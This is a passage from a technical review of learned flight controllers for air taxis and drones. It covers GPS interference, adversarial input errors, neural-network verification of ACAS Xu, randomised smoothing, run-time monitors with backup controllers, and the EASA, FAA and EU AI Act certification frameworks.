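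Many of these cases occur near conflict zones, but aircraft elsewhere are also at risk. Noëth (2026), in *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*, reports a disruption on 9 November 2026. A traffic simulator that draws each aircraft's losses independently would almost never produce a day like this, with dozens of aircraft affected. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) concludes in *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* that the FAA has more work to do against spoofing and jamming.

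Airline statistics may be a poor guide to how often air taxis would encounter satellite-navigation interference. An airliner at cruising height can be in direct view of a transmitter hundreds of kilometres away. Buildings and terrain would shield a low-flying air taxi from many distant transmitters, but it would fly much closer to any transmitter in the city.

### What happens on board

In December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. According to Mondo, an official account from February 2025 confirmed that the pilots had lost GPS and received "pull up" warnings while trying to land in fog. Interference kept the pilots from landing at their planned airport, but it was not the primary cause of the crash.

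Satellite data feed several aircraft systems, so one false signal can cause several errors. Hunt describes false terrain warnings, maps that place the aircraft miles from its actual path, and effects on clocks and weather radar. Pilots respond by silencing warnings, disconnecting clocks from GPS and navigating with ground transmitters, but a learned policy can do these things only if its designers provide the options.

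The clock errors also affect one remedy for packet loss described earlier, which gives the policy the age of each message. If the software calculates this age by comparing the message's time stamp with a clock that GPS has set wrong, an old position can look new. A local counter that measures the time since the last message arrived would avoid this error, but it could not measure the message's delay in transit.

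### From metres to ε

Wang and colleagues used an ε of 0.03 in their traffic simulation. In an airspace 20 kilometres across, that value would equal 600 metres if a simulator divided positions by the airspace's width, or 300 metres if it scaled them from −1 to 1.

The table uses the first scale and, where an error depends on speed, an aircraft at 90 metres per second.

| Source of error | Position error | Equivalent ε |
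|---|---|---|
| LTE delay rises by 275 ms | 25 m | 0.001 |
| Average ADS-B age at 33% loss | 45 m | 0.002 |
| Largest position error per coordinate in the attack by Zongo and colleagues | 60 m | 0.003 |
| No messages for 5 seconds, under hold-last-value | 450 m | 0.023 |
| The example above | 600 m | 0.03 |
| A spoofed map shift of one mile | 1,609 m | 0.08 |

On this scale, ordinary message loss causes errors about a tenth as large as ε = 0.03, a long outage causes errors close to ε, and spoofing can cause errors larger than ε. This comparison applies to the attack by Wang and colleagues only if their software scales positions this way.

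Panda and colleagues measure ε in standard deviations. If positions are spread evenly over the same 20 kilometres, one standard deviation is 5.8 kilometres, so their maximum ε of five would be 29 kilometres, which is wider than the airspace. The distances in their scenario may be much smaller.

A single ε also covers quantities with very different plausible errors. If speed is scaled to a maximum of 90 metres per second and heading to a full circle, an ε of 0.03 allows a speed error of 2.7 metres per second and a heading error of 11 degrees. A designer could instead set a separate limit for each sensor, based on its measured errors.

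### Errors that move together

An attacker using FGSM can raise or lower each input separately, but a spoofer who shifts an aircraft's reported position cannot. If the policy uses neighbours' positions relative to that aircraft, every neighbour appears displaced by the same distance in the same direction.

If the east–west positions of three neighbours affect the Q value of the best action by 0.05, −0.05 and 0.05 per unit of change, a gradient attack with ε = 0.03 can lower the value by 3 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0045. A common shift of the same size lowers it by only 0.0015, because two of the effects cancel. A common shift of one mile, equivalent to 0.08, lowers it by 0.004, assuming the network responds linearly over that distance. This is nearly as much as the gradient attack, even though the attacker cannot control each position separately.

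A policy hardened against gradient attacks can therefore still fail under a consistent error, as in the spoofing experiments mentioned earlier. If interference shifts every aircraft's measured position by the same amount, their relative positions stay correct, but landing sites and buildings appear in the wrong places.

### Possible routes for an attacker

An attacker can make only coarse changes through most of the external routes that Ghazanfari and colleagues describe, such as false satellite signals and jamming of the command link. Their survey cites a test in which false traffic signals triggered spurious advisories from ACAS X, the table-based collision-avoidance system, in about 44% of simulated encounters. The rate was nearly 79% for encounters between 2,350 and 13,300 feet above the ground. The average deviation was roughly 590 feet. Much urban air traffic would fly below that altitude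 band, so the 44% figure may be the better guide.

An attacker could also mislead many aircraft without interfering with their radios by compromising a ground service that provides traffic, terrain or landing-site data. The policy would then receive consistent but false data.

A full gradient attack probably needs access to the aircraft's computers. The survey lists possible routes, including compromised software suppliers, pilots' tablets and poorly separated onboard networks. Its evidence for many of these routes comes from conventional aircraft, and it found no demonstrated attack on the telemetry links of an eVTOL.

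Unlike the other external routes, a camera image gives an attacker many separate inputs to influence from a distance. In work cited by Ghazanfari and colleagues, printed patterns reduced the average precision of aircraft detectors by up to 48%. The detectors only recognise aircraft in images, so the result does not show how a flight policy would respond when a detector misses an aircraft.

### Using the measurements to test a policy

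None of these measurements had a learned controller in the loop, so they indicate how often a policy might receive late, missing or false data, but not how it would fly. Baltaci and colleagues published their Munich traces, which could help to test this in simulation by setting when each message arrives. This would preserve any bursts of loss that can't be seen in a single loss rate, although an air taxi would pass through the cells faster than their drone did.

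Recorded GPS interference is harder to reuse. If a policy turns left where the original aircraft flew straight, the remaining recorded positions no longer match its flight. The simulator would have to subtract the original aircraft's true positions from its reported ones and add the resulting error to the policy's own path. Even then, the error might have been different on the new path, because the strength of the false signal varies with the aircraft's location.

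## Mathematical proofs and run-time safeguards

Replaying measured delays or interference in a simulator tests a policy only against what the recording contains. A mathematical proof covers every condition within a stated set, including conditions that nobody has recorded. A run-time safeguard takes control from the policy when the aircraft nears danger, so it does not require a proof about the policy.

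### Bounding a network's output

Whereas a gradient attack searches for one harmful observation, neural-network verification calculates limits on the output that hold for every observation within ε.

Suppose a policy turns if y is positive and otherwise holds its course. It has two inputs and two neurons, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

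y = h₁ − h₂

For the observation x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, y is 0.6 and the policy turns. With ε = 0.2, an attacker can set x₁ anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and x₂ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. The simplest method works through the network one layer at a time:

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.4 and 1.2, so h₁ does too.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.6, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.6.
3. y therefore lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

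The lower limit is negative, so this does not prove that the policy always turns. But no attack can reach −0.2, because h₁ is smallest when x₁ is 0.3 and h₂ is largest when x₁ is 0.7, and x₁ cannot have both values at once.

A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Over its range, h₂ never rises above the straight line 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15. Subtracting that line from h₁ gives

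y ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.15

which is at least 0.1 for all permitted inputs. This proves that no attack within ε stops the turn.

Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact limit. If x₁ is at least x₂, y equals 2x₂ and cannot fall below 0.2. Otherwise h₂ is zero and y is at least 0.4. Splitting on every neuron of a 300-neuron network could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, so verifiers split only where the straight-line limits are too loose. The best tools in the 2026 verification competition used this combination, called branch-and-bound (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

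### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of this field developed around ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. ACAS Xu originally stored its policy in tables of more than 2 gigabytes. These were too large for older avionics, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), so researchers proposed replacing them with 45 neural networks that need about 3 megabytes. The networks learned by imitating the tables, not by trial and error in flight.

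Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, which are no turn and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chooses a network based on its previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft reach the same height.

A network has far too many possible inputs for an engineer to check its answers one at a time, as they could with a table. In 2017, Katz and colleagues listed ten properties the networks should have. One was that the system orders a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Applying the properties to the relevant networks gives 186 checks, some of which originally took days, while others never finished.

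In 2026, three tools completed all 186 checks with a limit of about two minutes each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so the networks failed about a quarter.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists eight teams. The competition grew to 13 tools in 2026. The table shows 2026 results for four control benchmarks and a set of deliberately difficult image-recognition problems.

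| Benchmark | Checks | Solved by the best tool | Tools that solved all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 186 | 186 | 3 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 60 | 60 | 9 |
| Quadrotor stability (inner loop) | 80 | 80 | 2 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Difficult image recognition | 60 | 38 | 0 |

The quadrotor result is the closest to inner-loop control, but the third-best tool solved only nine of the benchmark's 80 checks. The benchmark replaces the physics of a two-dimensional quadrotor with a small network trained to approximate it, so the proofs apply only to the approximation. Applying them to the aircraft requires a separate bound on the approximation error.

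Verifiers can be wrong too. In a competition between verification tools, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from one tool and 58 from another that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner had one such result. Rounding is another difficulty, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers. A longer-term aim of the competition is to make tools output proofs that a separate program could check.

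### From one decision to a whole flight

A proof that a neural network will command a turn is not enough to show that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because that also depends on the distance to the obstacle, how fast the aircraft turns and what the network commands a second later. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) calls a proof about the network alone open-loop and a proof about the network and the aircraft together closed-loop.

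A closed-loop proof needs a model of the aircraft's motion. From a set of possible starting states, the verifier calculates a set that contains every state the aircraft could be in one step later, then repeats this for each later step. If none of these reachable sets contains a collision, the modelled aircraft cannot collide during that time. Exact sets soon become too complicated, so most tools use larger, simpler ones. The excess can accumulate, and if an enlarged set contains a collision, the result is inconclusive.

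*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used this approach to verify two simplified, open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. Bak and Tran (2022) found the prototype ACAS Xu networks unsafe in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, one second at a time, to see whether two aircraft that started more than 18.5 kilometres apart could reach one. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before the network received them.

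Bak and Tran's assumptions favoured the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed each advisory immediately and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. The search still usually found a near mid-air collision within a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, failed in the same way. In one case, the system turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path when it was already moving clear. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

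Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. When the aircraft started at different heights, 150 million simulated encounters produced only about seven near mid-air collisions. No aircraft equipped with the system flew faster than 343 feet per second in those collisions, but the backward search found a collision in which one flew at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft carrying it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (at least 592 knots), which is faster than any air taxi flies. A second proof is closer to urban traffic but covers only one pair of fixed speeds, 200 and 185 feet per second (118 and 110 knots).

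Both proofs check for a collision once per second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. At the lower pair of speeds, aircraft on a direct collision course take at least 2.6 seconds to cross the zone, so they cannot cross it between checks, but aircraft that only graze its edge could. Bak and Tran note that established methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

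Closed-loop verification still works with much smaller networks than open-loop verification. The open-loop verification competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, whereas one controller in *Closing the Loop* (2026), a comparison of closed-loop tools, has two hidden layers of 25 neurons. Network size may be less of an obstacle for an inner loop with a few dozen inputs than for a policy that uses camera images. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) listed realistic camera and lidar data, random disturbances, and systems with many state variables among the main open problems.

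### Adding noise to get a guarantee

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network or the aircraft's dynamics. The software adds random noise to every observation before the policy receives it. A small malicious change is then hard to distinguish from ordinary noise, which limits how much it can alter the outcome.

Cohen and colleagues proved a version for classifiers in 2019. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to policies facing an attacker who adapts during the episode. Let g be the probability that a flight ends well with the noise but without an attack, and σ the standard deviation of the noise on each input. The attacker's budget, B, is the square root of the sum of all squared changes over the whole flight. Then

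probability of a good outcome under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − B/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If g is 99%, the guarantee is 91% for B = σ and 63% for B = 2σ.

If 10,000 simulated noisy flights end without a collision, g is at least 99.97% with 95% confidence. For B = σ, the theorem then guarantees that at least 99.25% of attacked flights avoid a collision. The upper bound on the collision rate therefore rises from 0.03% without an attack to 0.75% with one, which is far too high for passenger flights.

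The guarantee also weakens as flights get longer. An attacker who changes 20 inputs by 0.03 at each of 316 steps, the average flight length of SafeDQN-X in the traffic simulation described earlier, uses a budget of

B = 0.03 × √(20 × 316) ≈ 2.4

Even with σ = 1, more than 30 times the attacker's ε, a 99% success rate yields a guarantee of only 48%. Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in the video game Pong, where their guarantee was useful for a single round of about 100 steps but did not scale to a full game.

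For that single round and for balancing a pole on a cart, the guaranteed performance of the smoothed policies was better than the measured performance of unprotected policies under attack. Smoothing allows some actions to change, whereas a proof of the whole return that checks each decision separately becomes useless or impractical to calculate if even one action might change. However, a smoothed policy always flies with noisy data. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) reports that the guaranteed return is significantly lower than the return the same policy can achieve without noise, and proposes a training method to narrow the gap.

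### Why a guaranteed return may allow collisions

Kumar and colleagues also use the theorem to guarantee a minimum average return. Suppose this minimum is L, no flight can score more than M, and a flight with a collision scores at most C. The share of flights that collide can then be no more than

(M − L)/(M − C)

If the maximum score is 100 and any flight that collides scores 0, a guaranteed average of 95 means that at most 5% of flights collide. But if a drone that collides just before landing can still score 95, every flight could collide and the average could still be 95.

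Increasing the collision penalty helps, but applying the theorem directly to the outcome "no collision" is simpler, because the theorem works for any yes-or-no result. Other methods emphasise bad flights. *CROP* (2021) gives a lower bound for a chosen percentile of the return as well as for its average. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) bounds an exponential function of the return, which can give low returns extra weight. These bounds still depend on how much the reward formula penalises a collision.

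### What the proofs say about missing messages

An open-loop proof covers every input in the box the verifier specifies, but it does not establish whether the true state still lies inside that box. The closed-loop proof by Bak and Tran assumes that correct data arrive every second. Neither proof covers packet loss unless someone adds it to the model.

Smoothing can treat an old message as an attack, because under hold-last-value the policy receives the true value plus an error. If a neighbour flies at 20 metres per second and five consecutive one-second updates are lost, the errors are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 metres, with a combined size of 148 metres. With noise of 50 metres, a 99% success rate falls to a guarantee of 26%. That is a weak guarantee for such a simple fault, and this much noise would already make close traffic hard to manage.

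Reachable sets handle loss more naturally, since a missing message simply lets the set of possible positions grow. Suppose a neighbour's position is known to within 10 metres and the neighbour can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s². Without messages, software that assumes constant speed is wrong after t seconds by at most

10 + ½ × 2 × t² metres

which is 35 metres after five seconds and 110 metres after ten. At each step, the verifier must show that the policy's action is safe for every position in the set. When a message arrives, the set shrinks back to 10 metres.

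The set can grow much faster for an inner loop. At the instability rate of 3 per second used in earlier examples, it can grow about twentyfold in one second.

A proof of this kind usually has to assume a maximum outage length, so its guarantee depends on the evidence for that limit. ADS-B messages come about twice a second, so a proof for outages of up to five seconds no longer applies if more than ten messages in a row are lost. If losses are independent, the next ten messages are all lost about once in 65,000 times at a loss rate of 33%, and about once in 165 times at 60%. Such runs are more common when losses come in bursts.

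### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance puts a simple, verified controller on standby, much as a safety pilot stands by on the X-62A. It works in five steps:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts where that action would take the aircraft before the next check.
3. If the backup controller could still bring the aircraft to safety from there, the monitor allows the action.
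4. Otherwise the aircraft has reached the switching boundary, and the backup takes over.
5. The policy regains control once the aircraft is well clear of the boundary. The extra distance prevents rapid switching back and forth.

Engineers then have to prove only that the monitor switches in time and that the backup works. They can leave the policy unverified, provided it has no other way to affect the aircraft.

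Braking distance gives a simple switching boundary for tactical deconfliction. Suppose two drones fly directly towards each other at 20 metres per second. Both have a monitor and a backup that brakes to a hover at 4 m/s², and braking begins up to half a second after the check. Each drone needs

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 60 metres

to stop, so together they need 120 metres. To stop at least 100 metres apart, they must switch at 220 metres.

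If the latest message is A seconds old and the monitor uses hold-last-value, the neighbour appears 20A metres further away than it is. The monitor therefore has to switch at a measured distance of

220 + 20A metres

or 320 metres after five seconds without a message. A monitor that ignored the age of the message would switch at a true distance of 120 metres. If both did so, the drones would stop just as they met.

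The larger margin may also make a drone brake for traffic that is no threat, because it adds 600 metres after 30 seconds without data. Frequent stops could block a busy route or drain the battery. If the neighbour can speed up, the margin must be based on the neighbour's maximum speed, which makes unnecessary stops more common.

Stopping is less practical for a fast air taxi. At 90 metres per second and a deceleration of 3 m/s², braking alone takes 1,350 metres, so the backup would more likely turn or climb. The monitor must predict the flight path to the end of whichever manoeuvre the backup uses, unlike the one-second action filter that Zongo and Wei tested.

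An inner loop needs the same kind of margin, measured in degrees. If the backup can recover from a tilt of 30 degrees and the tilt grows exponentially at the earlier rate of 3 per second, a monitor has to switch to the backup at 22 degrees when its data is 0.1 seconds old, and at 16 degrees when its data is 0.2 seconds old.

### A monitor with the same false data

The monitor can add a margin for old data because it can measure their age with a clock, but this margin does not cover false data that arrive on time. If an attacker makes each drone appear 100 metres further away to the other, both again switch at a true distance of 120 metres and meet as they stop, even though no message was lost and both monitors worked as designed.

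This weakness is much less serious for small gradient attacks. If the attacker can shift each of the neighbour's two position coordinates by at most 5 metres, the measured distance changes by no more than about 7 metres, and the monitor can add that to its margin. The same shift may drastically change the policy's output, but the backup will still take over in time. Spoofing is harder to cover this way because a one-mile error would require an equally large margin.

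The usual reply is to give the monitor its own sensor, such as an onboard radar, camera or lidar, which can measure the distance to a neighbour without satellite navigation or radio messages. The monitor can then use the shorter of the sensed and reported distances, so an attacker who wants to hide a neighbour has to deceive both sources. However, a false alarm from either source can then trigger the backup. The sensor must also reach beyond the switching boundary, which is easier at 220 metres than at the several kilometres a fast air taxi may need.

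A second source helps only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. If each source misses a neighbour 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both miss it 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each sensor's failures have a shared cause, such as fog or a common software fault, both miss it about 1 time in 900. ADS-B and a ground service that relays ADS-B positions are not independent, because both depend on the neighbour's satellite receiver.

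The backup controller needs trustworthy data as well. A drone that hovers using a spoofed position can drift towards a building while its own data show it standing still. An onboard backup that relies on inertial sensors avoids this for a short time and, unlike the backup in the experiments by Haroon and colleagues, does not need a radio link. But errors in its position and speed estimates grow, so the drone soon needs somewhere safe to land or another way to measure its motion.

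### Learned or classical contingency management

The simplicity that makes a backup easy to verify can also make it perform poorly. Alvarez and colleagues measured this trade-off for contingency management, which chooses routes and landing sites but does not stabilise the aircraft or keep it clear of traffic. They compared two learned agents with a set of hand-written rules and with aircraft with no contingency system.

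| System | Reached a landing site |
|---|---|
| SACD-A (learned) | 95.2% |
| D2MAV-A (learned) | 91.6% |
| Hand-written rules | 76.1% |
| None | 46.2% |

Most of the gap came from one hazard, an area of poor navigation placed so that most planned routes crossed it. Under the rules, 21.8% of aircraft were lost there, compared with 0.07% under SACD-A. The rules allowed any route with an estimated risk below a threshold of 0.2, and they used incomplete information about the hazard. Lowering the threshold led to longer detours, and more aircraft ran out of energy. Learning outperformed these rules, but a better classical planner might close much of the gap. Alvarez and colleagues plan to add a real-time risk assessment to the rules and repeat the comparison.

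The learned agents' results also varied less between simulations, by under 2 percentage points compared with about 6. This shows that the agents were consistent in the simulated conditions, which included neither false data nor lost messages. It is not enough to support the paper's interpretation that the agents understand uncertainty better.

Training required more than 266 million simulated flight hours. These hours are not evidence of safety the way test hours are, because the agents kept changing. At one stage, as an agent learned to run out of energy less often, it began to forget how to avoid hazardous areas. To make this less likely, the team doubled the store of past experience used in training, from 4 million to 8 million simulation steps. Some of the learned routes contained unexpected turns that might be unsuitable for real operations.

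The rules are much easier to analyse. They divide the remaining energy by the rate of use to estimate the remaining flight time, then compare that estimate with the time needed to reach the destination. If the energy reading is 10% too high, the estimated flight time is 10% too long, so an engineer can add a margin for the error. Predicting how a learned agent would respond to the same error requires verification or testing.

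A designer could let the learned agent choose the route while a simple energy rule rejects any landing site beyond the aircraft's safe range. This design would keep much of the agent's advantage in avoiding hazards and give engineers a short rule to verify. The rule would need an energy measurement separate from the agent's, since a false reading shared by both could send the aircraft to a site it cannot reach.

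## What regulators would need before approving a learned controller

A short rule that an engineer can check by hand also suits how aviation authorities approve software. Certification rests on an argument that traces each possible hazard to the code and tests that control it. A learned policy can perform well in every test and still leave some of the steps between a hazard and those tests unsupported.

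### From hazard to test

Engineers first assess how the failure of a function would affect the aircraft and the people on board. The severity of the outcome sets a maximum failure rate for the equipment and an assurance level for the software. The table gives the targets from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) special condition for small vertical take-off aircraft, for the category that covers commercial passenger flights and flights over cities.

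| Severity | Typical outcome | Maximum rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious injuries or a large loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | A slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ | D |

In this category, no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however unlikely. Expectations are lower for small drones. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) suggests level D may be appropriate for them, even for systems that could cause loss of control.

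A wrong inner-loop command is probably catastrophic when an air taxi is near the ground, but an error in tactical deconfliction may be only major if a separate collision-avoidance system would catch it.

Software does not wear out, so engineers normally do not assign it a failure rate. They control its errors through a rigorous development process, for which the main standard is DO-178C. For example, a drone might be required to slow down if another aircraft will come within 100 metres in the next 30 seconds. An engineer writes a formula for the predicted distance, a few lines of code to calculate it, and tests on both sides of the 100-metre limit. A reviewer can trace the requirement to the code and back, and the engineer must explain or remove any code that serves no requirement.

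A trained network has no lines of code that each implement a particular requirement. One of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks has about 13,000 weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement either. According to the FAA, the designer of such a network cannot derive lower-level requirements that describe it or show that those requirements cover the higher-level ones. Conventional methods still work for the hardware and code that run the network, but they show only that the computer evaluates the network correctly.

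Coverage tests, which check that the tests have exercised all the code, also lose most of their value, because a single observation runs nearly all of the short loop of multiplications, additions and comparisons that evaluates a network. Failure analysis is less useful too, because engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

An applicant could instead treat the network's errors as random failures and estimate their rate. For a deconfliction policy that decides once a second, a target of 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour allows one harmful decision in 360 million. For an inner loop that makes 50 decisions a second, a target of 10⁻⁹ allows one in 180 trillion, far beyond what any test programme could demonstrate. Running the same network on three computers would not help, because all three would make the same error on the same observation.

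### What European and US documents cover

Four documents set out most of the European and US thinking on learned software in aircraft, and none is a binding rule. The most ambitious is EASA's concept paper on artificial intelligence. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning to the techniques covered and introduces Level 3, advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. A drone that resolves conflicts without anyone's approval would probably be Level 3.

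mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, quotes EASA's own caution that the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". Even so, a concept paper can acquire legal force in individual projects. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA stated that it was already applying the first two through special conditions, which are binding requirements for a particular design.

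The agency's 2025 rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, is closer to becoming law but narrower in scope. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work under their oversight. Reinforcement learning is to be covered later, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026.

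Detailed specifications bind an applicant only when a regulation or an aircraft's certification requirements refer to them. In its terms of reference for this work, EASA lists the regulations that may change, including those on air taxis, drone traffic services and information security.

The FAA's roadmap is a strategy and creates no new requirements. It separates learned AI, which engineers freeze before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing during operation. A frozen policy can go through approval as part of the aircraft's design, but every retrained version needs its own assurance. The FAA treats learning in flight as a research topic that may require new regulations.

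For now, the FAA works out the evidence with each company in project-specific issue papers. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA expected to issue a policy statement in late 2024 asking applicants to disclose early any use of AI. The roadmap cites as its framework a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The FAA's power to approve aircraft comes from aviation law, so the revocation does not affect it.

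The fourth document, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), is a joint standard from the industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. It was at Draft 7 when its committee presented it to the FAA in August 2025. Authorities often accept such standards as a way to show compliance, so it could have more practical effect than the other three. Issue 1 covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, and only up to assurance level C. Reinforcement learning is deferred to Issue 2. The committee was aiming to publish Issue 1 in June 2026, while an earlier EUROCAE listing gave a target of 31 December 2026.

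| Document | Status | Reinforcement learning | Highest level covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Proposal, June 2026 | Included | Advanced automation |
| EASA rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, November 2025 | Left for later | Automatic action under human oversight |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy, 2024 | A frozen policy counts as learned AI | No fixed limit, but low-risk uses first |
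| SAE International and EUROCAE standard | Draft, August 2025 | Left for Issue 2 | Assurance level C |

An applicant might try to get around the exclusion in the joint standard by training a second network to imitate the recorded decisions of a reinforcement-learning policy, much as the ACAS Xu networks imitated tables. This is supervised learning, so it would fit the wording of Issue 1. But the training would treat the recorded decisions as correct, and the applicant would still need separate evidence that they were.

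### Data, scenarios and operating conditions

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and for evidence that the data are representative. It also asks whether validation covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

These requirements fit reinforcement learning poorly, because the policy learns from experience it generates in a simulator rather than from a collected and labelled data set. An authority would therefore need to know whether the simulated gusts, message losses and neighbouring aircraft resemble those on the real routes. It would also have to examine the reward function, since a policy that gains more from arriving early than it loses by passing close to traffic will learn to fly too close. Proposed Issue 03 appears to allow for this, since its assurance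 process, according to mefby, covers training scenarios as well as data.

When engineers cannot trace a learned component's decisions to requirements, EASA partly compensates with the operational design domain, a precise description of the conditions the component can handle. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) covers how to define it. Engineers can then at least show that a decision occurred within the declared conditions. For a deconfliction policy, those conditions would include packet loss and position error.

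The joint standard sets performance thresholds for the whole system and accepts a stated amount of error. This approach works better for random errors than for errors an attacker chooses.

### Deliberate attacks and the AI Act

Suppose a deconfliction policy makes a dangerous turn for one in a billion of the observations it might receive. If observations occur at random and the policy decides once a second, it will make such a turn 3.6 times per million flight hours on average. An attacker with access to the network's gradients may find such an observation in a single gradient step.

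Aviation handles attackers under separate security standards. DO-326A, published in Europe as ED-202A, defines the process. DO-356A / ED-203A describes methods, and DO-355A / ED-204A covers security after entry into service. In outline, an applicant works through four steps:

1. List every route into the aircraft's systems, including data links and maintenance equipment.
2. Work out what an attacker could do through each route, using the severity classes from the safety assessment.
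3. Judge how difficult each attack would be.
4. Add protection until the most severe outcomes are hard enough to cause, then test that protection.

These standards count malware and forged data as attacks but exclude electromagnetic jamming. A forged ADS-B message therefore belongs in the security assessment, while a jammed message belongs in the analysis of link loss, even if the same person causes both.

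Neither the security standards nor the machine-learning standard fully covers gradient attacks. The security process, designed for conventional software, establishes who can change an observation but not how a network responds to a small change. The machine-learning standard covers the network but excludes information security. SAE International and EUROCAE approved a subgroup on the subject in July 2025, and its charter was still being prepared that August.

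The EU AI Act names these attacks in Article 15, which requires protection, where appropriate, against "adversarial examples", meaning inputs designed to make a model err. Most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first response to this obligation.

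The European Commission gave August 2026 and August 2027 as the original start dates for the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that these dates have moved to December 2027 and August 2028. For an aircraft maker, the date EASA's own rules take effect matters more.

Until the standards are linked, an applicant could use the security assessment to set a separate ε for each input. Twelve of the 20 inputs to the traffic policy by Wang and colleagues describe neighbouring aircraft, whose broadcasts anyone with a transmitter can forge. If the assessment shows that an attacker cannot reach the other eight, their ε can be set to zero.

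In the earlier worked example, an attack on 20 inputs lowers the value of the best action by 0.03, which overturns its lead of 0.02. An attack on 12 inputs lowers it by 12 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.018, so the controller still chooses that action. Both calculations use an ε of 0.03, but forged broadcasts can contain much larger errors, so these 12 inputs may need a larger ε than studies typically allow.

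### When messages stop

Aviation engineers treat packet loss as part of link performance. For the command link of a remotely piloted aircraft, they specify how long an exchange may take and how likely it must be to finish in that time once begun. They also specify how often the link must be available and how often an error may go undetected.

An availability of 99.9% allows 3.6 seconds of outage per flight hour. That could be one outage of 3.6 seconds or 180 gaps of 0.02 seconds, so an approval would also have to limit the length of any single outage.

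If the link stays down beyond a set time, the aircraft follows a lost-link procedure, such as holding its position, returning or landing. EU product rules require many small drones to have a predictable way to recover the link or end the flight with less risk to others. These procedures assume that onboard software keeps the aircraft stable. Lin and colleagues flew a model whose learned inner loop runs over Bluetooth, so a two-second timer would be of little use to it.

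Lost-link procedures do not help when a nearby aircraft stops broadcasting while the drone's own command link still works. A deconfliction function therefore needs a separate limit on how old its traffic data can be.

### SAFE-RL and the gaps in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno et al., 2025) presents SAFE-RL, a framework that supports such arguments for learned policies. Its three goals are readiness for real conditions, risk management, and human oversight and control. The framework divides these goals into ten subgoals and uses 17 questions to examine them.

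The designer must support each answer with evidence. The team chose questions because a conventional safety case starts from a claim, which can encourage its writers to look only for evidence that supports it.

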